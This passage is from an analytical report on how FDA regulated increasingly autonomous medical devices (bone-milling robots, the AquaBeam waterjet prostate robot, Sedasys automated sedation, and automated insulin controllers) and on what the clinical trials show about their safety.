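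German patients sued over injuries they attributed to ROBODOC. In one case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2006 that a doctor who uses a new method must warn the patient that it may have unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the injury was nerve damage, a known risk that the doctors had disclosed. The judgment was about consent, so it is not evidence that the robot was defective.

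### What FDA asked of each robot

FDA cleared ROBODOC for hip replacement in August 2008, 16 years after its first operation. The company claimed ROBODOC was the first active robot FDA had cleared for orthopaedic surgery, according to Citeline's *Robodoc's surgical system cleared by FDA*. It went through 510(k) as a class II device, although the first machine of its kind might be expected to need a De Novo request or a PMA.

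Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) names three predicates for ROBODOC: an early Mako guidance system, the NeuroMate brain surgery robot, and da Vinci, which a surgeon operates remotely. None of them mills bone by itself. The company compared the four devices on their use of scans, surgical plans, machine instructions, registration and robotic arms. ROBODOC and the Mako system look nearly identical in this comparison because it omits who moves the cutter. The company also described ROBODOC as "under direct control by the surgeon", although the surgeon's main control during milling is the ability to stop it.

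FDA's reviewers evidently decided that automatic cutting did not raise a different question of safety and effectiveness, or they would have had to refuse the 510(k). That was a generous reading, because a surgeon supervising an automatic robot may not notice in time that it is cutting in the wrong place. That risk does not arise with the Mako system, where the surgeon does the cutting.

All later clearances followed the same route. FDA classifies both robots as "stereotaxic instruments", a class II device type it defines as a rigid frame for positioning probes in the brain or spinal cord.

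| Robot and joint | Cleared | Who moves the cutter | Clinical evidence in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, hip | 2008 | Robot | Two US trials with manual control groups |
| Mako, hip | 2010 | Surgeon | None |
| Mako, total knee | 2015 | Surgeon | 89 patients, no control group |
| TSolution One, total knee | 2019 | Robot | 115 patients, no control group |

For hips, the more autonomous robot came with much more evidence. Integrated Surgical Systems submitted tests on cadavers and 20 greyhounds, as well as its two trials, in which hip scores were equivalent to those after manual surgery. Mako's evidence consisted of tests on artificial bones and cadavers, according to Innolitics' *Mako Surgical Corp Robotic Arm Interactive Orthopedic System-THA*. But Mako could also point to its own earlier robots and to several navigation systems already on the market for hip surgery, whereas ROBODOC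 had no predicate that worked the same way. FDA may have wanted more evidence for ROBODOC because it was a newer type of machine, rather than because it was more autonomous.

Review times are no better a guide. FDA took 324 days to review ROBODOC (database entry *K072629*) and 38 days to review the early Mako system that ROBODOC cited as a predicate (*K052851*). But the Mako application was a Special 510(k), a faster procedure for changes to a company's own device.

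The two knee clearances are a fairer comparison because the demands were similar. Both companies ran a trial under an investigational device exemption, which is FDA's permission to test an unauthorised device on patients. (CMS's *TSolution One Total Knee Arthroplasty Clinical Trial* lists the exemption for TSolution One.) Both compared complications with published rates for manual surgery instead of with a control group, and both measured alignment at three months. TSolution One was also supposed to halve the share of misaligned knees. That share was 32% in a review of earlier manual operations and 13% in the trial. But the company could say with about 96% probability only that the reduction was at least 37%, which is large but less than half.

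Published rates are a poor substitute for a control group. In the TSolution One trial, the main safety measure combined seven complications that together affect about 7.6% of patients after manual surgery. At that rate, eight or nine of the trial's 115 patients would have had one, but none did. This is probably because the patients were healthier than average, since the trial excluded people with previous open knee surgery or severe deformity. It is unlikely that the robot eliminated these complications.

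Mako's trial also recorded none of its listed complications, but the list did not include a saw tooth left in the knee. Two of the 89 patients needed a second operation to remove a foreign body, apparently a broken saw tooth. Surgeons also left two bone markers in one TSolution One patient, who did not need another operation.

TSolution One's maker also cited Mako's knee clearance as support, arguing that the two robots had the same intended use and "similar operational principles". Mako's earlier clearances therefore helped both ROBODOC and TSolution One reach the market. Lee and colleagues found clinical data for all three level 3 robots in their study, but these records suggest that any rule behind that pattern depends at least as much on how new the device is and the type of operation as on autonomy.

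### Does a more accurate cut help the patient?

The best evidence on Mako comes from RACER-Knee, a British randomised trial that appeared in *The Lancet* in August 2026. The trial included 339 patients and 33 surgeons at ten hospitals, according to University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had had robotic surgery. To keep this secret, the surgeons made small sham cuts in the conventional group where the robot's pins would have gone, and every patient had the same CT scan. Vaishya (2026), in *RACER-Knee Trial*, gives the main results:

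| | Mako | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between planned and achieved leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Forgotten Joint Score at one year (higher is better) | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 16 of 168 | 16 of 171 |

The Forgotten Joint Score measures how far patients can forget their artificial joint. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 12-point benefit, and the confidence interval runs from 7.5 points worse with Mako to 4.5 points better. It therefore excludes a benefit that large, and a small benefit would hardly matter to patients. Pain, walking and length of hospital stay were also similar. The robotic operations took about ten minutes longer and cost around £950 more.

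The trial is good evidence against a large difference in safety between the robotic and conventional operations, but it is too small to detect a modest one. With 16 patients affected in each group, the true difference could be roughly six more or six fewer per 100 patients. The University of Warwick describes the robotic operation as being as safe as the conventional one, which is a firmer conclusion than the data support. Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery, but bias in its favor is not much of a concern because it took no part in the analysis and its product did not outperform conventional surgery.

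This result changes how one should read the earlier studies. Nine months before, *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (Sodhi, Eaton-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had pooled the published evidence and reached the conclusion in its title. The team included Andrew Metcalfe and Edward Davis, who also led RACER-Knee. Much of the earlier evidence came from observational studies or small trials, often without masking. Patients who know a robot helped with their operation may expect a better knee, which could affect how they answer a questionnaire. *Efficacy of MAKO robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, another meta-analysis, found better alignment and function scores with Mako but no clear long-term advantage in function or implant survival.

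Registry data can show rarer events, but patients aren't randomly assigned to robotic or conventional surgery. HealthDay's *AAOS* (2024) describes a study by Kirchner and colleagues of 9,220 US patients aged 65 or over with cementless knee implants. Within two years, 1.16% of the robotic group and 1.30% of the conventional group had a revision. Infection and loosening were more common reasons for revision in the robotic group, but the differences were not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. Two years is early to judge a knee implant, and the RACER-Knee team plans to follow its patients for ten years.

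Knee patients treated with ROBODOC have been followed for longer. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,400 South Korean patients to ROBODOC or conventional surgery and found similar function and implant survival in the two groups after at least ten years. In knees, then, both robots have performed about as well as ordinary instruments. None of these studies compared the two robots directly, so they do not show which design is safer.

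For hips, the important question is whether newer robots reduce dislocations, and the evidence conflicts. *Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review, cites two large or recent retrospective comparisons that found fewer dislocations, or fewer revisions for dislocation, after robotic surgery. In one, 46% of patients whose hips dislocated after conventional surgery needed a revision, compared with none of those whose hips dislocated after robotic surgery. However, surgeons who choose the robot may differ from those who don't, and so may their patients. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, 93% of delegates agreed that robotic surgery does not significantly reduce dislocations. Pooled analyses that include ROBODOC may understate what newer robots can do, because Honl's results make robotic surgery as a whole look worse.

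Better accuracy has not helped patients more, partly because the gain is small. In RACER-Knee it was less than one degree, and conventional surgery was already fairly accurate. More fundamentally, surgeons do not know exactly where the implant should go. Davis thinks the precision will be useful once surgeons better understand the ideal position for each patient, and the Asia-Pacific delegates noted that nobody has defined the safe position for an individual hip. Until then, a robot may carry out a mediocre plan very precisely. This limits both designs equally, because in both the surgeon approves the target before the cutting begins.

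It also weakens accuracy as a reason for approving a robot more easily. The trial behind TSolution One's knee clearance used alignment as its main measure of effectiveness and showed convincingly that the robot could follow a plan. RACER-Knee suggests that following a plan accurately may not affect how a patient's knee feels a year later, and in Honl's trial the group with the straighter stems had more dislocations. A manufacturer that claims lower risk for a bone-cutting robot therefore needs evidence on dislocations, fractures, revisions and function, not only on accuracy.

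## A waterjet robot for the prostate: more automation tested in a randomised trial

The Mako and TSolution One knee trials had no control group, but AquaBeam, a robot that cuts away prostate tissue with a jet of salt water, was tested in a randomised trial. Its maker, PROCEPT BioRobotics, compared it with the standard operation before FDA authorised it in December 2017. Fewer men had complications with the robot, but one complication accounted for almost all of the difference, and it is not clear that automation prevented it.

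### How the surgeon plans and the robot cuts

As men age, the prostate often grows and squeezes the urethra, which carries urine from the bladder. Doctors call this benign prostatic hyperplasia. The standard operation is transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP). The surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and controls every stroke of an electrically heated wire loop that shaves away the excess tissue. Afterwards, many men have retrograde ejaculation, in which semen flows back into the bladder. It is not dangerous, but it reduces fertility and many men dislike it.

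The waterjet operation, Aquablation, separates the planning from the cutting. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017) reproduces FDA's decision summary, which describes the equipment and the surgeon's part in using it:

1. The surgeon inserts the waterjet handpiece through the urethra and an ultrasound probe through the rectum. Arms clamped to the bed rails hold both in place.
2. On the live ultrasound image, the surgeon finds the bladder neck, the outer capsule of the prostate and the verumontanum, a small mound where the ejaculatory ducts open.
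3. The surgeon sets the angles, width and depth of the cut, and the software turns these settings into a treatment profile.
4. The surgeon presses a foot pedal to start the jet. Motors then rotate the nozzle and move it lengthwise to follow the profile.
5. The surgeon watches the cutting on the screen and can change the pump power or stop.

Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 2, which seems right because the surgeon specifies the cut and the machine carries it out. *Surgery 4.0* grades bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery at level 4, so it would presumably put AquaBeam at level 4 too.

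In PROCEPT's trial, the whole procedure took about as long with the jet as with TURP, but the jet cut for about 4 minutes on average, compared with 27 for surgeons performing TURP. A surgeon supervising the jet therefore has much less time to notice a mistake. But the surgeon plans on a live image rather than an earlier CT scan, so a shift between planning and cutting should be easier to see than with the bone-milling robots.

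### The WATER trial

The trial, called WATER, enrolled men at 17 centres between November 2015 and December 2016, according to *WATER versus WATER II 2-Year Update*. The men had moderate to severe symptoms and prostates of 30 to 80 mL. The researchers assigned two men to the waterjet for every one assigned to TURP. The surgeons knew which operation each man had, but the patients and the second team that saw them after discharge did not. Checks during follow-up found no systematic failure of the blinding.

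The main measure of effectiveness was the change in a 35-point symptom score after six months. The main measure of safety was the share of men who had certain complications within three months. The researchers graded complications by the treatment required, and counted those of grade 2 or higher and lasting ones of grade 1, such as retrograde ejaculation.

| | Waterjet (116 men) | TURP (65 men) |
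|---|---|---|
| Mean fall in symptom score | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Main safety measure | 29 (25.0%) | 26 (40.0%) |
| Lasting retrograde ejaculation, among sexually active men | 8 (11.3%) | 16 (36.4%) |
| Grade 2 (such as drugs or a transfusion) | 19 (16.4%) | 11 (16.9%) |
| Grade 3a (procedure without general anaesthetic) | 4 (3.4%) | 2 (3.1%) |
| Grade 3b (procedure under general anaesthetic) | 3 (2.6%) | 3 (4.6%) |
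| Grade 4 (life-threatening) | 1 (0.9%) | 0 |

The waterjet relieved symptoms about as well as TURP or better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points worse to 4.0 points better, and the researchers had decided to accept a result up to 4.7 points worse. The waterjet also did better on the safety measure, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain, because the interval runs from 1 to 29 fewer affected men per 100.

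That advantage is almost entirely in grade 1 complications. *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* (Triantafyllou, Arseniou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 studies and gives WATER's journal results, which differ slightly from FDA's. Lasting grade 1 complications affected 7% of men after the waterjet and 25% after TURP. Complications of grade 2 or higher affected 20% and 23%, which is not a significant difference. A simple calculation from those percentages gives a range from about 16 fewer to 10 more men per 100 with these complications after the waterjet. WATER therefore does not show that the robot prevents the complications that need treatment, but it does not rule out a useful reduction.

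The sexual benefit was also limited to ejaculation, which is narrower than "preserved sexual function" suggests. Erections did not change in either group. Overall sexual function, counting both erections and ejaculation, worsened in 33% of men after the waterjet and 53% after TURP, but this difference did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. The benefit for ejaculation lasted, and over five years men who had TURP scored an average of 2.7 points worse on an ejaculation questionnaire.

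### What protected ejaculation?

The waterjet differs from TURP in at least three ways that could matter: a motor moves the cutter, the cutter is not hot, and the surgeon marks in advance which tissue to spare. WATER compared the whole procedure with TURP, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed. Separating their effects would require more trial groups, such as one in which surgeons performing TURP deliberately spared the same tissue around the verumontanum, and another in which they steered a waterjet by hand.

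The planned sparing of tissue is probably the most important factor, because it protects the area around the ejaculatory ducts and the benefit appeared in ejaculation. WATER found similar rates of bleeding and scarring in both groups, whereas a steadier cutter that made the operation safer in general would probably have reduced those too.

The lack of heat may have helped, but some of the operations did involve heat. According to *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update*, surgeons used cautery, which seals blood vessels with heat, after the jet had finished in the first 46 waterjet patients, or 40% of the group. Comparing those men with the rest would only hint at the effect of heat, because the surgeons had also gained experience by the time they stopped using cautery.

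Automation could still matter indirectly if a motor follows the planned contour better than a hand can. In men with prostates of 50 mL or more, only 2% lost ejaculation after the waterjet, against 41% after TURP. This could be because large prostates are harder to cut accurately by hand, but it could equally be because TURP exposes the ducts to more heat in larger prostates. These figures also come from only part of the trial, which makes them less reliable than its main results.

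FDA could authorise AquaBeam without knowing whether the benefit came from the automation or from sparing tissue, because patients receive both. The question matters more to anyone citing WATER as a reason to favour automation. If sparing tissue produced most of the benefit, a surgeon with a simple tool and a better plan might achieve much of the same result.

### Bleeding and the return of cautery

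Unlike a waterjet, the heated loop used in TURP seals blood vessels as it cuts. This made little difference in WATER, where one man needed a transfusion after the waterjet and none did after TURP. But the trial excluded men with large prostates and men taking anticoagulants, who are more likely to bleed.

PROCEPT then sponsored WATER II, which treated 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 mL and had no comparison group. Surgeons controlled bleeding without cautery, by pulling a catheter balloon against the bladder neck. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that six men needed a transfusion around the time of the operation and six had delayed bleeding that needed a transfusion or cautery. Another review, *Pharmacological and interventional treatment of benign prostatic obstruction*, reports that ten men had transfusions and five went back to the operating theatre.

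Surgeons later began to cauterise selected points at the bladder neck after the jet finished. The same review cites a study of 801 patients in which 1.4% to 2.5% needed a transfusion with this method and ordinary catheter traction. Growing experience may explain some of the improvement, and the patients were not the same as those in WATER II. Still, cauterising by hand seems to have reduced the robot's main harm.

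Rarer and more serious harms occurred in other series. Among 178 men treated at five centres, 7.9% returned to the operating theatre to have clots removed or bleeding stopped, and one had a perforated rectum. In a series of 174 men at one hospital, one had a fatal (grade 5) complication. Neither series had a comparison group, so they do not show whether TURP would have done better.

Symptom relief lasts well in most men. In both WATER and WATER II, symptom scores were still about 15 points lower after five years, according to Urology Times' *Mohamad Baker Berjaoui, MD, on WATER and WATER II findings in BPH*. The share of men who needed another operation was 3.9% after four years in one series of 330 men, but 12.9% in the series of 174, where average follow-up was under three years. The rate was highest, at 24.2%, in men with prostates of 150 mL or more.

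### Laser surgery as the comparator

For large prostates, laser enucleation is the tougher comparison. The surgeon uses a laser to peel the enlarged inner tissue out of the capsule. WATER III compared this operation with the waterjet procedure in prostates of 80 to 180 mL at five hospitals in Germany and Britain. The waterjet group had 98 men and the laser group had 88, according to HealthDay's *Aquablation appears to be safe, effective for enlarged prostates* (2025).

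UroToday's *Aquablation versus Transurethral Laser Enucleation of Large Prostates and the WATER III* (2026) reports 12-month results. Symptom scores improved by about 15 points in both groups. The laser removed more tissue and improved urine flow more, but 86% of men kept normal ejaculation after the waterjet, compared with 23% after the laser. Incontinence at three and six months was also more common after the laser than after the waterjet.

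The gap in ejaculation is large enough that it is probably real. Its exact size is less certain because only 89 of the men were sexually active and the trial was only partially randomised (Ritter, Stein and colleagues, *WATER III*). PROCEPT also paid for the trial, as the European Association of Urology's *Waterjet surgery for an enlarged prostate can offer relief* (2025) discloses.

WATER III does not isolate the effect of automation either, because the manual laser operation also uses heat and removes far more tissue. A man who cares most about preserving ejaculation has good reason to choose the waterjet, while one who wants the strongest urine flow may prefer the laser. Whether the more autonomous tool is safer therefore depends on the comparator and on which harms the patient most wants to avoid.

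### Men with prostate cancer

FDA originally required AquaBeam's label to warn against using it in men with known or suspected prostate cancer. FDA (2023) cleared a new label without that warning. PROCEPT had submitted data on men in WATER whose cancer was found only during follow-up, and a study of men with prostate cancer that found no sustained rise in tumour cells in the blood after the procedure. The robot is still cleared to relieve urinary symptoms from benign enlargement. Men with cancer may now have the procedure for those symptoms, but FDA has not cleared it as a cancer treatment.

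### FDA's De Novo decision

PROCEPT applied directly for a De Novo grant in April 2017, on the basis that no device on the market could serve as a predicate. FDA granted it eight months later. The novelty seems to have been the jet rather than the automation. FDA's *Classification of the Fluid Jet System for Prostate Tissue Removal* (2018) defines the new device type as one that cuts with pressurised fluid and either images the area or works with an imaging system. The definition does not include automatic motion, so it would apparently also cover a jet that the surgeon steered by hand.

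FDA listed the risks as bleeding, pain, incontinence, sexual dysfunction, perforation of the bladder, capsule or rectum, infection, electric shock, and removal of the wrong tissue or too little of the right tissue. Loss of human control is not on the list as a risk of its own. FDA dealt with it through the special controls:

- The manufacturer must measure how accurately and repeatably the jet hits its target, and test its effect on tissue outside the target.
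- It must verify the software and analyse what happens if the software fails.
- It must show in animals that the jet does not injure neighbouring tissue. (PROCEPT tested AquaBeam on eight beagles, and on potatoes in the laboratory.)
- It must train doctors to use the device, including how to override or stop the cutting.
- It must collect clinical data on symptoms and all adverse events, and summarise them on the label.

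The remaining controls cover matters such as sterility and electrical safety, which apply to many devices.

FDA then compared the waterjet's benefits and risks with those of TURP. It found that the waterjet relieved symptoms no less well and had similar risks, apart from a lower rate of retrograde ejaculation. It concluded that the safety profile was "better than for TURP". Unlike in a 510(k), the agency openly counted a safety advantage in the new device's favour. The advantage may not have changed the outcome, because a robot that merely matched TURP would probably have passed too, as its benefits would still have outweighed its risks.

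FDA's statement that the device raised no safety concerns beyond those of typical operations such as TURP is open to question. A surgeon performing TURP can also cut the wrong tissue, but with the robot a software fault could cause that injury by steering the cutter. FDA evidently took this difference seriously, since it required the software analysis and the training in how to stop.

### Later versions through 510(k)

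Once AquaBeam had its own device type, it could serve as a predicate. In March 2021 FDA cleared a version with a network connection and new firmware, and PROCEPT relied on existing clinical data, according to Innolitics (2021). In June 2026 FDA cleared an AquaBeam with unchanged technology.

A bigger change came in August 2024, when FDA cleared HYDROS, PROCEPT's next robot, with AquaBeam as the predicate. HYDROS has an optional AI feature that outlines the prostate capsule and places four landmarks for the cut, including its start and end. The surgeon can adjust the landmarks. PROCEPT supported the application with bench, usability, simulated-use and cadaver tests, and the application's summary contains no clinical trial. In October 2025 FDA cleared an updated AI model for placing the landmarks, with the first HYDROS as the predicate.

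HYDROS came too late for Lee and colleagues to grade. With the AI feature on, the machine proposes part of the plan and the surgeon approves it, which is closer to level 3 than level 2. The robot moved up the autonomy scale through 510(k), on less clinical evidence than the original needed. WATER's results do not fully apply to the new feature, because the surgeons in that trial placed the landmarks themselves. If the software sets the end of the cut a few millimetres too far and the surgeon accepts it, the jet could remove tissue the plan is meant to spare.

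HYDROS also gives the surgeon less control, which may make the operation safer. Both robots have a protection zone around the verumontanum, where the jet should not cut. AquaBeam let the surgeon change the zone's orientation in the cross-sectional view. HYDROS keeps the orientation fixed, so the surgeon cannot misplace the zone in that view but also cannot adjust it for a man with unusual anatomy.

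## Automatic sedation and automatic insulin: two machines that dose patients

Some machines control the dose of a drug rather than a blade or a jet, and they involve the same trade-off between fewer complications and less human control. Engineers call them closed-loop devices. Each one measures the patient, compares the result with a target or limit, changes the dose and measures again, much as a thermostat controls heating. In an open loop, a person reads the measurement and changes the dose.

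Sedasys, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave patients the sedative propofol during examinations of the gut. FDA first refused it, then approved it with tight restrictions, and it left the US market about three years later. Automated insulin delivery systems, by contrast, moved from the highest device class down to class II, and several companies now sell them.

### How Sedasys controlled the drug

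Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient breathing. Its US label therefore allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the two usual choices for sedation during a colonoscopy. A nurse could give a different sedative with an opioid, directed by the gastroenterologist doing the examination, or an anaesthetist (in the United States, a specialist doctor or nurse) could give propofol. Ethicon designed Sedasys so that the gastroenterologist and nurse could use propofol themselves.

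The machine monitored blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also checked whether the patient was responsive, by playing a sound and vibrating a handset until the patient pressed a button. It controlled the drug as follows:

1. The clinician entered a dose rate, which could not start above 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The machine gave a loading dose over three minutes and then continued at the entered rate.
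2. If oxygen saturation fell to 92%, or breathing began to slow, a yellow alarm sounded and the machine paused the drug. Once the reading recovered, it restarted at a lower rate.
3. If saturation fell further or breathing stopped, a red alarm sounded and the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.
4. The machine also raised the oxygen supply as saturation fell, from 2 litres a minute to 8 and then 12.

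Other red alarms did not change the dose, and the doctor had to decide what to do. Low blood pressure, for instance, may come from a nerve reflex, in which case reducing the propofol may be wrong.

Sedasys could lower the infusion rate by itself, but only a clinician could raise it. Even then, the machine enforced a three-minute wait between increases and limited them according to how the patient responded to the handset. This makes sense because too little propofol means a few uncomfortable minutes, while too much can stop the patient breathing. If a false alarm causes the machine to lower the dose, the patient loses some comfort but comes to little harm.

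However, clinicians could bypass most of the automatic limits by pressing a button for an extra dose. The machine blocked the extra dose only if less than 90 seconds had passed since the previous one. If the patient's oxygen was dangerously low, the machine displayed a warning but still gave the dose. In Ethicon's main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these extra doses made up 27% of the propofol.

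### A trial against nurses, not anaesthetists

The trial enrolled 1,000 adults at eight US centres in 2007. Researchers randomly assigned them to Sedasys or to their centre's usual sedation, which was midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The trial was open-label and industry-funded, as NEJM Clinician notes.

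The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long oxygen saturation fell below 90%. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 100.

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys (358) | Colonoscopy, usual sedation (363) | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys (138) | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation (141) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean oxygen score (lower is better) | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Saturation below 90% for over 15 seconds | 18 (5%) | 56 (15%) | 17 (12%) | 24 (17%) |
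| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds | 127 (35%) | 119 (33%) | 52 (38%) | 57 (40%) |
| Mean recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

The improvement in colonoscopy was large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the smaller one in upper endoscopy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.315). In both groups, two centres had much worse oxygen scores than the rest. The colonoscopy result held without those centres, although the size of the benefit probably depends on how risky a centre's usual sedation is.

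Breathing stopped about as often with Sedasys as without it, so the machine seems to have kept oxygen levels up without preventing pauses in breathing. The extra oxygen may explain much of its advantage. Patients in the other group also received at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but no machine automatically raised the flow. The two groups also received different sedatives. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from closed-loop control of the propofol, just as PROCEPT's prostate trial could not separate the effects of automation from those of sparing tissue.

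FDA worried more about depth of sedation. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) in the other group. Some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. By a simple calculation, Sedasys could lead to anywhere from slightly fewer to about three more overly sedated patients per 100, so this difference could also be chance. No Sedasys patient died or went into hospital, but with only 496 patients, the true rate of such events could be as high as about 1 in 165.

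Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) nevertheless advertised a reduction in the risks of oversedation. Medindia's earlier announcement, *Pivotal Study Shows Physician/Nurse Teams Using SEDASYS(TM) System Reduced Risk*, explains the apparent contradiction, because it treats low oxygen as a clinical sign of oversedation. Sedasys did better on that sign, but no better and possibly worse when staff assessed the depth of sedation directly.

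The choice of comparator limits the result further. The trial gives clinics that rely on nurses and midazolam a fairly good reason to consider the machine, but it is much less useful to clinics where anaesthetists give propofol, because it had no group sedated that way.

### Refusal, appeal and a restricted approval

Sedasys was a class III device and needed a PMA. In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions. The panel wanted one team member to do nothing except monitor the machine and the patient's airway, and it wanted special training and a study after launch. It also voted 6 to 4 for an age limit of 70, which FDA and Ethicon later replaced with a limit based on general health.

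FDA does not have to follow its panels, as The Pink Sheet Daily's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* points out, and in 2010 it refused the application. It gave three reasons, all about patients who become too deeply sedated:

- The cases in the trial did not justify letting a wider group of staff give propofol than the drug's label allowed.
- Ethicon proposed to train staff to manage such cases, but had not tested in a clinical study whether the training worked.
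- An additional course in airway management was not an adequate substitute for training in general anaesthesia.

Ethicon appealed. The FDA commissioner's office let the company use an uncommon procedure, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. Karen Licitra, a senior Ethicon executive, maintained that the trial had already shown the system was safe and effective, NS Medical Devices reported. Regulators in Europe and Canada had approved the system in May 2010.

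FDA granted the PMA on 3 May 2013, with restrictions on three things:

- **Patients.** Only adults who were healthy or had mild disease could have the procedure with Sedasys, and only for colonoscopy or upper endoscopy. The trial had also admitted a few people with more serious disease.
- **Staff.** The person managing sedation could have no other task. That person needed training in propofol, in recognising deepening sedation and in keeping the airway open.
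- **Setting.** An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available. FDA expected Ethicon to write this into its contract with every facility.

US law allows FDA to attach such restrictions to a PMA when they are necessary for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The agency can impose them instead of refusing approval when a device works well in most patients but staff may not cope with the rare emergency. FDA also set out what Ethicon would have to show to have the restriction on setting removed. One study of 866 patients would check whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the restriction in place. Another study, of 7,430 patients, would count the times an anaesthetist had to rescue a patient. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would also keep the restriction in place.

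### Safety reasons and commercial ones

Before the refusal, anaesthesiologists' groups had questioned the safety of the approach, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. Anaesthesiologists also stood to lose work, since Citeline put the potential US market at 15 million procedures, while Johnson & Johnson had an interest in selling the machine. We can't tell from these interests whether patients would have been safe.

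The safety objection does not depend on the anaesthetists' support, because the trial recorded cases of unintended deep sedation and nobody had tested the training. On the maker's side, Randy Hickle, the anaesthesiologist who conceived Sedasys, replied in Becker's ASC's *Sedasys launches computer assisted personalized sedation system* that its dosing restrictions, automatic oxygen and alarms reduced the danger. These features may well have made emergencies rarer, but they did not resolve FDA's question of whether a nurse and a gastroenterologist could rescue a patient if an emergency still occurred.

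Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, probably for commercial reasons. FDA had approved software fixes for it on 15 March of that year, according to beudamed's *P080009 S012*, which the agency would have been unlikely to do if it were forcing the device off the market. The restriction on where Sedasys could be used probably hurt sales, because a clinic saves little by replacing an anaesthetist if it must still keep one on site. Low sales would have made it harder to recruit the 7,430 patients Ethicon needed to get that restriction lifted.

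### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and some people with type 2 diabetes also need to take it. Without enough insulin, blood glucose rises, and over hours this can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin can lower glucose until the person has a seizure or loses consciousness. An insulin pump supplies a steady background flow and gives larger doses for meals.

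Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, connects a pump to a glucose sensor worn on the body. The current version, Control-IQ+, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the insulin every five minutes, according to Dexcom, which makes the sensor. Innolitics' *DEN190034* says the software can raise, lower or suspend the background flow of insulin. If it predicts glucose above 180 milligrams per decilitre, it can also add a correction dose. The user is still supposed to request insulin for meals, so engineers call this a hybrid closed loop.

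Sedasys could leave every increase in the infusion rate to a clinician because stopping propofol is nearly always safe. An insulin controller has to raise the dose by itself as well as lower it, since either too much or too little insulin causes harm. It therefore needs an upper limit. Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump from Insulet, alerts the user to look for a problem if glucose stays high while automatic delivery is at its maximum. The user can also make it work like an ordinary pump by switching to manual mode, which FDA (2025) describes as an open loop with the algorithm disabled.

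Insulin controllers change the dose without a person approving each change, so they are more autonomous than Sedasys, which mostly delivered the sedative at a rate a clinician had chosen and sometimes reduced that rate.

### Why insulin controllers moved to class II

The early systems needed PMAs. Tandem's previous t:slim X2 system has one, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for it, and so does Medtronic's MiniMed 770G, as FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) shows. FDA then began to regulate the sensor, the pump and the controller as separate class II devices. It started with sensors, according to T1D Exchange. In December 2019, FDA granted a De Novo request for Control-IQ that it had received five months earlier. Later controllers could use the 510(k) pathway, as Omnipod 5's did.

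In FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the agency explained that it now had enough information to write special controls, and that the lower class would improve patients' access to beneficial innovation. Its earlier PMA reviews had presumably supplied much of that information. The special controls require:

- clinical data from the people who will use the controller, with separate evidence for children and normally for each type of insulin;
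- a study showing that users can operate it safely, and a training plan;
- sensors and pumps that meet FDA's standards for connected devices;
- tests showing that treatment stays safe when a connection drops or returns;
- a stored record of commands, alarms and faults;
- labelling that gives the rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis in the clinical study.

FDA can also require studies after launch, and it extended one for Control-IQ to children aged 6 to 13, according to Innolitics' *K200467*. The move to class II therefore made the route easier without removing the need for evidence from patients. PROCEPT, by contrast, added AI planning to its prostate robot without a new clinical trial. (The European Union puts closed-loop devices of this kind in its highest class.)

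When FDA cleared Control-IQ+ in May 2025, it also cleared a plan that lets Tandem make specified changes without a new submission.

### Time in range and severe low glucose

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+* (2025) reports a trial in 319 people with type 2 diabetes who needed several insulin doses a day. One group used Control-IQ+ for 13 weeks, and the other used injections or a pump without automated dosing. Both groups wore a glucose sensor.

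With Control-IQ+, time in range rose by 16 percentage points, or nearly four hours a day. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, fell from 8.2% to 7.3%. These gains are useful, but for people who switched from injections, they include the effect of using a pump as well as that of automation.

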